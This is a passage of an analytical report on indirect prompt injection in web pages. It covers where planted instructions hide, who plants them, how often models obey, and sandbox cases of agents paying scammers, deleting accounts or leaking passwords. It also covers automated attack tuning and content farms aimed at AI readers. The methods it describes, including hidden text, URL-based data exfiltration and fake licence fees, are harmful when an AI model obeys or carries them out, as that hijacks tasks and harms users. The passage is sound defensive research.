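### How an instruction differs from a claim

A user might ask an assistant to summarise a page about home insurance that contains an instruction for AI systems to recommend a certain insurer. The model then has two requests, only one of which came from the user. A well-trained model summarises the page and may mention the instruction, while a less robust one writes the recommendation. If the model can use tools, it may output a request to send a message or make a payment, which the surrounding software then carries out.

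A planted claim has to be plausible and relevant to the user's question. A false test result helps an antivirus maker only when someone asks about antivirus software, and other pages may contradict it. A planted instruction can appear on a page about any subject, and other pages can't refute it because it is neither true nor false. It can also tell the agent to do something the user never mentioned, such as visit another website. However, instructions are easier for a model or filter to detect than false reviews, which look just like true ones, because a sentence addressed to AI systems is out of place in an article on insurance.

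This may be why instructions did much worse than an invented metric in the 2026 sandbox tests by Luo and colleagues, even though they nearly always worked on Copilot in early 2024 when they were on a product's own page. The two teams used different systems and questions, so their results are only loosely comparable.

Some planted texts combine claims with instructions. One that appears on hundreds of pages of a single website describes the page as the authoritative source on its subject, then tells AI readers to trust no other source and to cite the page.

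### Where the text sits

A browser receives more from a website than it shows. The server first sends HTTP headers, short labelled lines with technical details such as the file type. It then sends the page's HTML, which usually contains several kinds of text that visitors never see. Developers leave comments, which browsers ignore. Site owners add structured data, often in a format called JSON-LD, so that search engines can read details such as a product's price without interpreting the prose. Metadata holds the page's title and the description that appears when someone shares a link. Styling can also hide an ordinary paragraph by shrinking it to nothing or making it white on a white background.

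People have planted instructions in all of these places. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched a large part of the public web and confirmed 15,387 of them:

| Place | Instances | Share of all instances |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | 51% |
| Ordinary page elements, such as paragraphs | 4,608 | 30% |
| Structured data | 1,996 | 13% |
| Comments | 675 | 4% |
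| Metadata | 221 | 1% |

The headers used nine non-standard labels, and 6,535 of the 7,887 instances used X-AI. Browsers don't display headers to visitors, but many AI systems probably won't see them either, because their software may discard the headers and pass on only the page. Structured data is more likely to influence an answer engine, since it exists to inform search software. Social networks and messaging apps also copy metadata into link previews, where another AI system may read it.

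Khodayari and colleagues loaded the pages in an automated browser in January 2026 to check how many of the 4,608 instances in ordinary elements a visitor could see. The text was visible in 236 cases, hidden in 2,703 and no longer there in 1,583. The remaining pages would not load. Common hiding methods were matching the text's colour to the background, covering it with another element, placing it outside the visible part of the window, and shrinking it.

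The researchers classify 87% of all instances as invisible, including those in headers, comments and other places that browsers never display. That figure is probably a little high, because they counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text. Some text below that ratio would be faint but readable.

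### Searching 1.2 billion web addresses

Khodayari and colleagues took their main sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They processed about half of its October 2025 edition, which came to 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They added 3,346 results from Censys and Shodan, which scan the internet for connected servers and so find some that no page links to.

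The researchers searched for phrases because using a language model on a billion pages would have been too slow and expensive. They collected phrases from academic papers and industry reports, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions, and substituted synonyms to expand the list to 3,963. They found 31,206 matches. Many came from tutorials and news articles that quote such commands to explain them, so two reviewers grouped similar matches and checked whether each text worked as an instruction to software. They accepted all matches in headers, reasoning that such a phrase was unlikely to be there by accident. In Common Crawl, 12,075 of 27,860 matches (43%) remained after this review.

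Those 12,075 instances were on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about one address in 124,000. All three sources together had 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts, but only the Common Crawl figures show how common planted instructions are. The researchers searched Censys and Shodan for the phrases themselves, so those results have no meaningful denominator.

The true number is certainly higher. The search missed instructions in images, most of those in other languages and any wording that the phrase list did not cover. A site can also send the instruction only to visitors it identifies as AI agents and send Common Crawl a clean page. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media.

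After the researchers removed small differences between the texts, such as the subject of a story the AI system should tell, 363 templates remained, and 54 of them covered 95% of all instances. The most common one, with 3,504 instances on 373 hosts, tells the reader to drop its instructions and return random numbers. Another 144 templates appeared only once.

One template, which tells the model to endlessly return a fixed string, appeared on 1,018 hosts, about half of the 2,042 in the study. The header label X-LLM appeared on 1,017. The counts are so close that they probably cover the same servers, and a single operator or piece of software may be behind them. If so, the hosts in the study reflect far fewer separate decisions to plant an instruction than their number suggests.

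Khodayari and colleagues also report that 99% of instances try to replace the model's current task, and suggest that defenders look for that pattern first. The figure is partly a result of how they searched. Most well-known phrases for finding planted instructions are commands to abandon the current task, so searching for them mostly finds instructions of that kind. The search would often have missed a page that politely asks AI assistants to mention a product.

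### Who plants instructions, and what for

Most of the instances in Common Crawl (80.6%) came from whoever ran the website. Another 17.6% were in material that other people had supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements. Only 1.8% (220 instances on 127 pages) were in comments and similar posts by users, the kind of attack that Zhang and colleagues simulated by having an outsider add text to a busy Reddit thread. Such posts may be more common than the figure suggests, since Common Crawl omits much of the social web.

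The researchers grouped the instructions by purpose. Some have more than one, so the instances add up to more than 15,387.

| Purpose | Instances | Hosts | Typical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers or endless nonsense |
| Data protection | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this page or reuse this biography |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | Include a certain phrase in your reply |
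| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Abandon your task and do something else |
| Reputation manipulation | 1,521 | 139 | Praise this product, or cite only this page |
| Data theft | 13 | 10 | Reveal your instructions or your passwords |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the two overlap heavily. At least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must have had instructions of both kinds. One text tells the model to return random numbers and then declares that any company training on the site gives up its intellectual property. The request for random numbers is evidently meant to keep scrapers away. Whether site owners may defend themselves this way is a question for the rules on manipulation.

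Planted instructions used to detect AI usually ask for a response that gives the software away. For example, an employer hides a line in a job advertisement telling AI systems to open the application with a particular phrase, which identifies any application containing it as coming from software. Less often, the text sends AI visitors to a honeypot, an address no person would visit.

Reputation manipulation, the category closest to the antivirus seller's aims, makes up a tenth of the instances. It covers promotion of products or content (1,040 instances), demands for citation (542) and demands for positive reviews (502). Nearly all the demands for citation come from one host. Job seekers planted 48 instructions for software that screens applicants, including one to give the candidate full marks and take five points off everyone else. Of the disruptive instructions, 157 contained commands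 to delete files or database tables.

Many of these texts are old. The researchers looked up earlier copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with an archived copy, 93% already had a planted instruction three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier. A search on a single date is more likely to catch long-lived text than text that came and went between two crawls, so these figures don't show that two-thirds of planted instructions survive for a year. The January 2026 check gives a rough idea of how quickly the text disappears. About a third of the instances in ordinary page elements had gone within roughly three months, often because a job listing had expired or a form had changed. A few sites may instead have shown the automated browser a different page.

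Planted instructions were most common on sites ranked between 100,000 and one million, and rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites. Job listings, shopping sites and web hosts had higher rates even among popular sites, while banks and airlines had low rates. An answer engine that favours well-known sites would therefore encounter fewer planted instructions than the overall count suggests, but nobody has measured how many.

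### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether this text works. They chose 100 different instructions, each with a page where it appeared, and had 13 models summarise the pages. Every model received every page in four formats, which made 5,200 runs. The researchers read each answer and noted whether the model had followed the instruction and whether it had pointed it out. The tests ran offline on saved pages, and the models had no tools.

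The formats differ in how much of the original page they keep:

| Format | What the model receives | Obeyed | Run failed | Obeyed, among completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Words only, with the HTML stripped out | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Snapshot | A structured description of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML | The page's code, including styling and comments | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
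| Raw response | The page's code plus the HTTP headers | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Plain text is the riskiest format for a model to read because it removes the evidence that text was hidden. A model reading the HTML can see that a sentence is styled white on white, which is a reason to distrust it. After software converts the page to plain text, that sentence looks the same as the rest of the article.

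Long pages caused most of the failed runs. A raw page can be many times longer than its readable text, and some models could not process all of it. The researchers warn against reading the low obedience rates on HTML and raw pages as resistance, because a model that produces no usable answer has not resisted the instructions. Still, failed runs explain only a small part of the difference. Leaving them out, as the last column of the table does, raises the obedience rate on HTML from 1.1% to 1.4%, still far below the 3.9% for plain text. This correction is imperfect because the small models failed most often and were also the most obedient, so the missing runs might have had a higher obedience rate than average.

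The rate for plain text may also be too low. Stripping the HTML normally removes comments, metadata and headers, so if some of the 100 instructions were in those places, the models never received them in plain text. The problem is clearest for headers, the most common hiding place, because they reach the model only in the raw format.

Smaller models obeyed more often, though the relationship with size is uneven:

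| Models | Runs | Obeyed | Pointed out the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 8 billion parameters) | 1,200 | 50 (4.2%) | 4.8% |
| Medium (8 to 70 billion) | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) | 20.7% |
| Large (70 billion and above) | 1,200 | 14 (1.2%) | 13.8% |
| Closed (size not public) | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 25.1% |

Large models did worse than medium ones. The large group includes Llama 3.1 70B, which is older than most of the medium models, so how recently a model was trained may matter more than its size. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, almost never obeyed planted instructions in anything but plain text. Nearly all five of their lapses must therefore have come from the 200 plain-text runs, a rate of about 2.5%, while small models reached 8%.

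In six runs, the model recognised the instruction and followed it anyway. In some, it switched to German or adopted the requested style, and in others it produced the requested output with a warning about the page. The warning would help someone reading the answer, but not if other software used the output directly, for example by adding a candidate's score to a spreadsheet.

Across all models and formats, 81 of the 5,200 runs (1.6%) succeeded. The rate is low, but most of the texts were untuned, fixed sentences that site owners wrote or copied without knowing which model would read them. Many contain requests so absurd, such as printing one word five million times, that a model has good reason to refuse. The rate is weak evidence of how well a text would work if a fraudster had tested it on the target model beforehand. It also covers only summaries, and an agent that can act may behave differently.

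### What security companies found on live pages

Palo Alto Networks, Forcepoint, Zscaler and Google have each published the results of their own searches, and all found planted instructions on live sites. The first three sell products that block this kind of text, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. Google sells AI systems that attackers might target.

Google searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl for instructions aimed at AI agents, according to a post on its security blog. Software matched known phrases, Gemini judged whether each match was out of place on its page, and people reviewed the results. The team found pranks, attempts to keep AI crawlers away, requests to add context to summaries, and promotional instructions, one of which an automated marketing tool had apparently generated. One site tried to lure AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading. The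 team also found a few attempts to steal data and several to delete the files of anyone using an AI assistant. It judged most of these to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners and found little use of the more advanced techniques that researchers published in 2025.

The most quoted figure from the post is a 32% increase in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. Google identifies no victims and gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Common Crawl also collects a somewhat different set of pages each month, which could change a small count by itself.

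Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, describes twelve cases and 22 techniques from the company's own monitoring. The most elaborate case is a page advertising military glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The attacker expected an AI system to check the advertisement before publication and hid 24 attempts to make that system approve it. Some use invisible characters, some split a command across several page elements, and some repeat it in other languages. The attacker numbered the techniques in the page's code. Unit 42 first reported this case in December 2025 and believes it was the first of its kind on record. It knows of no confirmed case in which such a page fooled a working ad-review system.

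Other pages in the collection try to make an agent buy running shoes, make a donation, take out a paid subscription or send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Unit 42 rates each attempt by how much damage it would do if it worked, because defenders rarely find out whether it did. An instruction to delete a database therefore counts as critical, even if it was written as a joke in a comment and no agent has read it.

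Unit 42's proportions differ sharply from those in the Common Crawl study. Data destruction was the aim in 14.2% of Unit 42's cases, while Khodayari and colleagues found commands to delete files or tables in about 1% of theirs. A security company's monitoring probably picks up more malicious sites than a general archive does. Visible text was Unit 42's most common delivery method, at 37.8%, but Unit 42 counted methods within web pages, whereas half of the instances in the Common Crawl study were in headers.

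Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, analyses ten live pages. They include a comment that asks for an API key (a password that one program uses with another), a visible command to delete what may be a backup folder, and hidden text that sends the reader to the site's own front page. Sewani describes all of them as attacks, but some have other possible explanations. The comment that asks for the key also tells AI assistants not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the answer in a hacking contest, so its author may have wanted to stop contestants from using AI. The planted text on another page is labelled "AI funnies". Sewani reads the label as a disguise, but it may be accurate.

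Sewani also argues that similar texts on several sites "suggest organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition but say their data do not show coordination. People copy jokes and anti-scraping recipes from one another, which would also produce similar texts. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

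The reports overlap, so adding their cases together would count some sites twice. Unit 42 and Sewani both list the site with the $5,000 payment instruction. The running-shoe site appears in both Unit 42's list and Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.

Zscaler has the strongest evidence of organised fraud. Most of the planted text in the other reports doesn't look like an organised attempt to make money. Zscaler found a site made to look like documentation for a Python code library, with keywords that would bring it up in searches for that library. Hidden text and structured data on the page describe a common error and offer a $3 licence key as the fix, with a link to pay by card. The page's code can also transfer about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, and then display a fake key. Ten repositories under one account on the code-sharing site GitHub lead to ten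 such sites, including the one selling running shoes.

Even in this case, no victim is on record. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amount demanded on the page, and Zscaler suggests they came from earlier schemes. An incident database entry dated 3 July, the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), attributes financial losses to the two campaigns Zscaler documented. Zscaler's account does not support that, and the OECD labels the entry's summary as AI-generated.

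### When the instruction fits the task

Zscaler also built its own agent, with a web browser and a payment tool, and tested it on the fake documentation with 26 different models. Four of them paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No real money was involved. Zscaler had set no spending limit and had instructed the agent to work independently and choose its own tools, so this was a worst-case test. Zscaler doesn't report how many times it ran each model, so any of them might act differently in another run.

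The payment page worked on four of 26 models (15%), while no group of models in the summarisation trials obeyed in even 5% of runs. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts models and the second counts runs. But there is good reason to expect the payment page to work more often. A summariser has to abandon its task to obey an order to return random numbers, whereas a coding agent that reads about a missing licence key can treat paying $3 as a step towards finishing its task.

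The scam therefore depends at least partly on a planted claim that the software needs a licence. The structured data includes this claim and the price, as an honest seller's would. A model that believes the claim may pay without obeying any command, so training it to ignore commands on web pages might not prevent the payment. The fake documentation also offers human visitors the same payment options, and some of them could make the same mistake.

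In the second campaign, the models' answers depended on which other sites they saw. Scammers had copied DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at a similar web address. They hid text on the page instructing AI readers to rank it as the top source for searches such as "DeBank login". Zscaler asked the same 26 models which addresses they could trust. When the material included the real DeBank site, none of them accepted the fake one. GPT-5.4 called the fake site legitimate when the material included other websites but not the real one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it saw only the fake site. If the hidden command had been decisive, adding the real site should have made little difference. The errors look more like those in the data-void experiments, where the model had nothing to compare the page with.

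### What an agent can do after reading the page

Unit 42 and Sewani both stress that the damage from a planted instruction grows with the AI system's powers. An assistant that only writes summaries will, at worst, write a bad one. If the assistant controls a browser in which the user has logged in to other sites, the instruction could make it open pages that only the user should see. One of Sewani's examples directs AI readers to a site's administration page under the pretext of a security check. An agent that can run commands on a computer could delete files, and one that holds a payment card could spend money.

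To leak data, an agent must read text that an outsider wrote, have access to something private, and be able to send information out. A web agent can nearly always send information out, because fetching a web address transmits the address, including anything the agent has added to it, to the site's server. One honeypot in the collection by Khodayari and colleagues relies on this. Its text instructs the agent to request a page and add two values to the address, the name of its model and the sum of two numbers. If the agent obeys, both values are recorded in the site owner's log without anyone having to click a link.

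The honeypot's author wants only to identify AI visitors, but the same method would work on an agent that can search a company's files while it browses. A planted instruction could tell it to look up a customer list and attach the names to a web address. A user who asked for a summary of a supplier's page might get a good one and never learn about the second request. Unit 42 cites earlier demonstrations that planted text could leak sensitive information under certain conditions, but on live pages such attempts are few and crude. Khodayari and colleagues found 13 instructions aimed at obtaining secrets, including requests to email an API key or the AI system's own instructions to an address on the page.

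A rough estimate puts the present danger in proportion. The expected number of agents that obey a planted instruction is

N = T × n × s × c

where T is the number of tasks, n the pages that an agent reads for each, s the share of pages that contain an instruction, and c the rate at which models obey. Take a million tasks with 100 pages each, the Common Crawl share of one page in 124,000, and the 3.9% rate for plain text. The result is about 31 hijacked tasks in a million, and most of those would end in gibberish or an odd remark in the answer.

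The average understates the risk from targeted pages, because a fraudster chooses the topic and arranges for the page to come up in searches for it. For a developer's agent looking up the fake Python library, the chance of meeting a planted instruction rises from one in 124,000 to near certainty if the search works as the scammer intended. The obedience rate is also likely to be higher than 3.9%, because the page fits the task. Losses from a successful attack also rise with the agent's powers. An agent with a company's payment card and access to its files could lose more in one bad run than a summariser could in thousands.

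Published rates for particular models are therefore useful only if the test resembles the agent's actual work. Google says in its security post that its red teams, staff who attack its products to find weaknesses, constantly test Gemini against manipulation, but it doesn't report how often the attacks succeed. Two of the four models that paid in Zscaler's sandbox were Gemini models. GPT-5.4 was among the closed models that rarely obeyed in the summarisation trials, yet it accepted the fake DeBank site when the real one was missing. OpenAI has since put newer models into ChatGPT, so neither result necessarily holds for the version people use now.

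## What changes when a model writes the page

Language models wrote much of the manipulating text in the experiments so far, including the Reddit passages, the data-void pages and CORE's fake reviews. People can write such text too, as Nestaas and colleagues did when they wrote by hand the instructions that steered Copilot. Machine authorship changes the problem only if it lets a manipulator do something that human writers could not do, at least on the same scale.

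### What 10,000 pages cost

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, so the cost of generating N pages is

cost = N × (t_in × p_in + t_out × p_out)

where t_in and t_out are the tokens that the model reads and writes for each page, and p_in and p_out are the prices per token. Guerra and colleagues asked ChatGPT for 700 to 1,000 words per data-void page, along with the code for its layout. An allowance of 3,000 tokens covers both, and the instructions might take another 1,000.

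Prices vary between models and change often, so the first two rows below use assumed prices. The small model costs $0.20 per million tokens read and $1 per million written, and the flagship model costs $5 and $25. The vendor's rate is what Liu and colleagues paid, $14 for 13 posts, including putting them online. The human writer is assumed to produce one page an hour for $10.

| Source of the pages | Cost of 10,000 |
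|---|---|
| Small model | $32 |
| Flagship model | $800 |
| GEO vendor, including posting | about $10,800 |
| Human writer | $100,000 |

The human writer would also need 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. Even if the flagship model cost twice as much, its text would be more than 60 times cheaper than the writer's.

The saving shrinks if someone checks the pages, as Guerra's team did. At ten minutes a page and the same wage, checking 10,000 pages would take about 1,700 hours and cost about $17,000, far more than generating them. A manipulator who doesn't mind mistakes can skip the checking.

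### Where the machine-written pages are

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that by August 2026, 24% of Common Crawl pages with at least 500 characters of text contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. An average edition of Common Crawl has 1.59 billion pages of that length, so 24% would be about 380 million pages. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 editions, dating from January 2019 to August 2026, and ran two AI detectors on them. They corrected for the detectors' mistakes, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022, when very little text could have come from a language model.

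Most of this growth is probably not manipulation. The estimate includes text that a person wrote and a model revised. Machine text is most common on sites that other sites rarely link to, such as those of a hair salon in Germany and a roofing contractor in France. Their owners may only want help describing their services.

Machine text is concentrated on low-ranked websites, which limits how much a manipulator gains from volume. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by PageRank, Google's original measure of how many important sites link to a site, and found machine text on 27.5% of pages in the lowest tier and 11.6% in the highest. The two lowest tiers accounted for 79% of the overall increase in machine text. The gap hardly changed when the researchers compared pages with the same mix of languages, lengths and domain endings. Government and university pages had the lowest rates, about 6%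 each, compared with 29.5% for .com pages.

Poorly linked sites are a bad place to publish a planted claim. The old website did best overall in the data-void study, and Guerra and colleagues note that established domains are scarcer and more expensive than new ones. Even if a model fills a new site with 10,000 pages overnight, the site still won't have six years of history or links from other sites.

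Public platforms offer a way around this because they are already well linked and accept posts from strangers. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) collects earlier estimates, also made with detectors, that put machine-written text at roughly 40% of news contributions on Medium and Quora, over 5% of newly created English Wikipedia articles, and about 2.5% of a large sample of Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024. The estimates used different detectors and dates, so they are only roughly comparable. Moderation may explain some of the differences.

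The commercial side is growing fast. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*, report data from DoubleVerify, a company that measures online advertising. Ad requests from pages of low-quality AI-generated content rose about 4.5-fold, from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. The number of such sites rose more than fivefold between the second quarter of 2025 and the same quarter of 2026, while their total traffic quadrupled, so average traffic per site fell.

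These numbers provide little direct evidence about manipulation of AI readers. A page sends an ad request when someone loads it, so the count depends on visits and ad slots as well as the number of pages. Sites funded by advertising also need visitors, and a model that takes a claim from a page doesn't buy anything from the advertisers. However, a link in an AI answer can bring those visitors, so content farms have a reason to seek citations even if they don't care what the answer says.

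### Whether search favours machine-written text

AI-written text would be more useful to a manipulator if AI systems favored it over human writing. Dai and colleagues reported in 2024 that dense retrievers, which search by meaning, rank machine-written passages above human passages that say the same thing, which they called source bias. Xion and Nejdl (2026) reproduced the main result and then investigated where the bias comes from in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*.

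The test uses pairs of passages. One is a person's, and the other is a version of it that Llama 2, an older open model, rewrote to keep the meaning. Both go into the same collection, and the retriever searches it. The researchers score the ranking twice, once counting only the human version as the right result and once counting only the machine version. They then calculate

relative difference = (H − L) / [(H + L) / 2] × 100%

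where H is the score for human text and L the score for machine text. A negative number means that the retriever favours machine text. (The formula printed in the paper leaves out the division by two, but the reported figures include it.) On a set of scientific claims, a retriever called ANCE scored 15.3 for human text and 24.7 for machine text when only the top result counted, a relative difference of −47%. When the top five results counted, the difference fell to −14%, because both versions often appeared among the five. An answer engine that passes several pages to its reader model would therefore lose less human text than the first figure suggests.

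All the retrievers in this reproduction had been through the same kind of training, on MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions for which people marked the relevant passages. Xion and Nejdl compared two other retrievers with and without it, again counting only the top result:

| Retriever | Scientific claims, without | Scientific claims, with | General questions, without | General questions, with |
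|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +19.9% | −25.5% | +17.7% | −22.6% |
| E5 | −117.2% | −37.7% | +51.0% | −17.2% |

Contriever preferred human text until it had this training. E5 began with a strong preference that depended on the question set and ended with a moderate preference for machine text on both sets. Xion and Nejdl conclude that the bias comes from training and isn't inherent in this kind of search.

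*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 sets of questions. The five retrievers trained mainly on passages that people had marked as relevant favoured machine text in all 70 combinations of retriever and question set, and the preference was statistically significant in 61. General-purpose retrievers gave mixed results, and one called BCE strongly favoured human text on most sets. Length could have explained the preference for machine text, because the machine-written passages in these collections are often shorter than the human ones, but the preference remained after the researchers lengthened them.

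Researchers disagree about why retrievers favor machine-written text. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes the bias to retrievers overrating text with low perplexity, meaning predictable text, and machine-written text is usually predictable. But when Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the trained retrievers themselves, it matched relevance hardly better than chance. Huang and colleagues suggest more broadly that retrievers learn to reward style along with content, because the passages people mark as relevant tend to be more fluent and use more specific words than the rest of a collection, and machine text shares these features. In their data, the correlation between perplexity and retrieval score was only −0.02 to −0.03, which accounts for about a thousandth of the variation in scores. If style is the cause, it must involve much more than predictability.

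Huang and colleagues score each retriever's bias as the human share of its top five results minus the machine share, with higher places counting for more. Over the 70 combinations, the score averages about −0.10. Their collections pair human passages with machine versions, so an unbiased retriever would split the results evenly, and −0.10 means that machine text got about 55%. If a search engine had the same bias on a web where 24% of pages are machine-written, machine text would make up about 28% of its top results. At the current rate of growth, the web's machine-written share will rise by those four percentage points in about six months. Machine text is also concentrated on poorly linked sites, which may cancel out some of its advantage.

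### Whether the reader model favours it

The preference is much larger when a model chooses between two descriptions of the same thing. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, took 109 products from a shopping website and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a new description of each from a list of its features. They then showed a model each pair of human and machine descriptions, in both orders, and required it to recommend one product.

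When choosing between a human-written description and one by GPT-4, seven of eight models picked GPT-4's 79% to 96% of the time. The eighth, the smallest, picked it close to 50% of the time. When the alternative was by GPT-3.5, the eight models picked it 52% to 79% of the time. Research assistants who compared the same kinds of text preferred the human version. Of those who expressed a preference, 30% chose GPT-4's description and 34% chose GPT-3.5's. This makes it less likely that the models chose the GPT descriptions just because they were better written. Better writing may explain much of the effect for abstracts of scientific papers, where the assistants also preferred GPT-4's version, by 167 choices to 88.

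The order of the two texts also influenced the choice. In the product tests, GPT-4 chose whichever came first 75% of the time. Showing both orders prevents this habit from favouring either side, but it hides part of the preference. If a model picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks machine text in nine out of ten of the remaining cases, the measured rate is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

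although its preference is 90% whenever the content matters.

The journal *PNAS* published a later version of the study in 2025, with five models writing and the same five choosing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed its 21,828 valid choices to find out whether a model favours its own writing in particular. The analysis splits the share of choices that text by model i wins when model j is choosing:

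share(i, j) = average + appeal of i's text + j's general liking for machine text + γ, if i and j are the same model

The last term, γ, is the extra preference for a model's own writing. Over products, paper abstracts and film summaries, it was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it may be zero. The data could reliably detect only a preference of about 3.4 points or more. By comparison, every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, and people chose them 36% of the time. Żatuchin is also affiliated with the company Rankfor.AI, but the analysis uses public data that others can check.

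A preference for machine-written text that models share is more useful to a manipulator than a model's preference for its own text, because the manipulator doesn't need to know which model will read the page. The optimised strings in the ranking experiments often failed on models they weren't tuned on. Ordinary machine prose may work better across models because it doesn't depend on the quirks of one model.

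However, an answer engine usually compares different products rather than two descriptions of the same one, so the products' features and the model's prior knowledge of the brands also affect its choice. When real listings competed in the tests by Bagga and colleagues, machine rewriting helped only slightly. The large preference in the paired tests may matter mostly when the products are otherwise closely matched.

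Evidence from a live product also casts doubt on the idea that AI search tools generally favor fluent prose. Before their main experiment, Guerra and colleagues compared pages that ChatGPT retrieved and cited with pages that it didn't, for 282 difficult research questions. Pages with accurate technical terms had 2.3 times the odds of retrieval, and pages with statistics had 2.1 times the odds. Pages with fluent prose had a third lower odds of retrieval and 42% lower odds of citation. A model labelled the pages, and the comparison can't show how rewriting a page would change its odds. But the results suggest that sounding like a chatbot isn't enough to get a page retrieved or cited.

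### Automated trial and error

A writing model can also improve a text by testing versions on a copy of the reader, as CORE and AgenticGEO do. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Rose and colleagues) applied this method to planted instructions, using GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo to attack web agents, which operate a browser for a user. The tests ran on private websites, including a forum, a marketplace and a service for managing software projects, so they involved no real users or sites.

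MUZZLE runs the agent on an ordinary task, such as replying to forum posts, and records which parts of each page it reads. It ranks the places where a stranger could add text, puts a placeholder in the best one, and runs the agent again to see where the placeholder ends up in the model's input. A writing model drafts instructions to fit that context and tests them on the model behind the agent. Once a draft looks promising, MUZZLE tests it on the whole agent. If the attack fails, another model determines whether the text never reached the agent or the agent ignored it, and MUZZLE changes either the place or the wording.

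Syros and colleagues report 44 attacks in which the agent did everything the attacker wanted, such as deleting an account or handing over a password. This counts every successful run across 100 tests, so it includes repeated successes at the same aim. In many other runs, the agent began to follow the attacker's instruction but didn't finish. GPT-4o often returned to the user's task partway through, especially before an irreversible step, while GPT-4.1 usually carried on. Replies to existing posts and listings were the best places for the attack text, because new forum posts soon dropped out of sight. One successful run took about 15 minutes, including more than five to set up the test websites.

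The researchers also compared MUZZLE's texts with a fixed template from an earlier benchmark, running each ten times on three of the websites. The tailored texts succeeded in 86.7% of runs and the template in 20%. This comparison favours MUZZLE, because the researchers tested only aims for which MUZZLE had already found a working attack. None of the agents had dedicated defences, and their models were older than those now in leading products.

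The result shows that adapting text to the page and the agent helps a great deal. It doesn't show that a machine does this better than a person, since no human attacker could watch the agent and revise the text. A skilled person would probably improve on a fixed template too. Park and colleagues needed 30 to 60 minutes for each false account, so an automated search that takes 15 minutes is only modestly faster for a single attack. The larger gain is in staffing, because one person can start hundreds of automated searches at once.

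An attacker also needs a system to test attacks on. MUZZLE reads the messages between the agent and its model, which is possible when the agent runs on the attacker's own computer. When a product runs on a company's servers, an outsider sees only the final answer and perhaps a list of sources. CORE's results on commercial models show that this still gives some feedback, but the attacker learns less from each failure.

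Instructions on live pages show few signs of being tailored by a model. Khodayari and colleagues found mostly copies of a few dozen templates, and the text should have varied far more if many site owners had used a model to tailor it. But a phrase search would have missed much of the tailored text, because instructions written to look like a normal step in the user's task might contain none of the known phrases. Most people who plant instructions probably copy them, but the number who tailor them is unknown.

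### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known case of mass publishing aimed at AI systems is a group of pro-Russian websites called the Pravda network, or Portal Kombat. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, summarises the evidence. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024 and counted more than 190 sites in several languages. Later investigators found that it published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, or almost 10,000 a day. Because the sites seemed to be made with little regard for human readers, the investigators concluded that the network's main purpose was apparently to fill the training data of language models, a tactic they named LLM grooming. Sadeghi and Blachez audited ten leading chatbots in 2025 and found that about a third of the responses repeated the network's false stories.

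Alyukov and colleagues interpret such results differently. In *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (2026), they report limited evidence of deliberate manipulation. They argue that chatbots cite Kremlin-linked sites mainly because searches on obscure questions turn up little else.

Part of the disagreement is about which questions matter. An audit built around the network's own stories shows how chatbots handle those stories, but it is weaker evidence of how they answer ordinary questions about Russia or Ukraine. The one-third figure also doesn't show whether a chatbot learned a story in training or found it in a search. A link to one of the network's pages is evidence of a search, but an answer without a link could come from either.

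The network can be harmful even if the information-gap explanation is right, because a propagandist can exploit or create data voids. A network that publishes 10,000 articles a day is likely to have something on many obscure questions, and it doesn't need to outweigh reliable sources on questions they don't cover.

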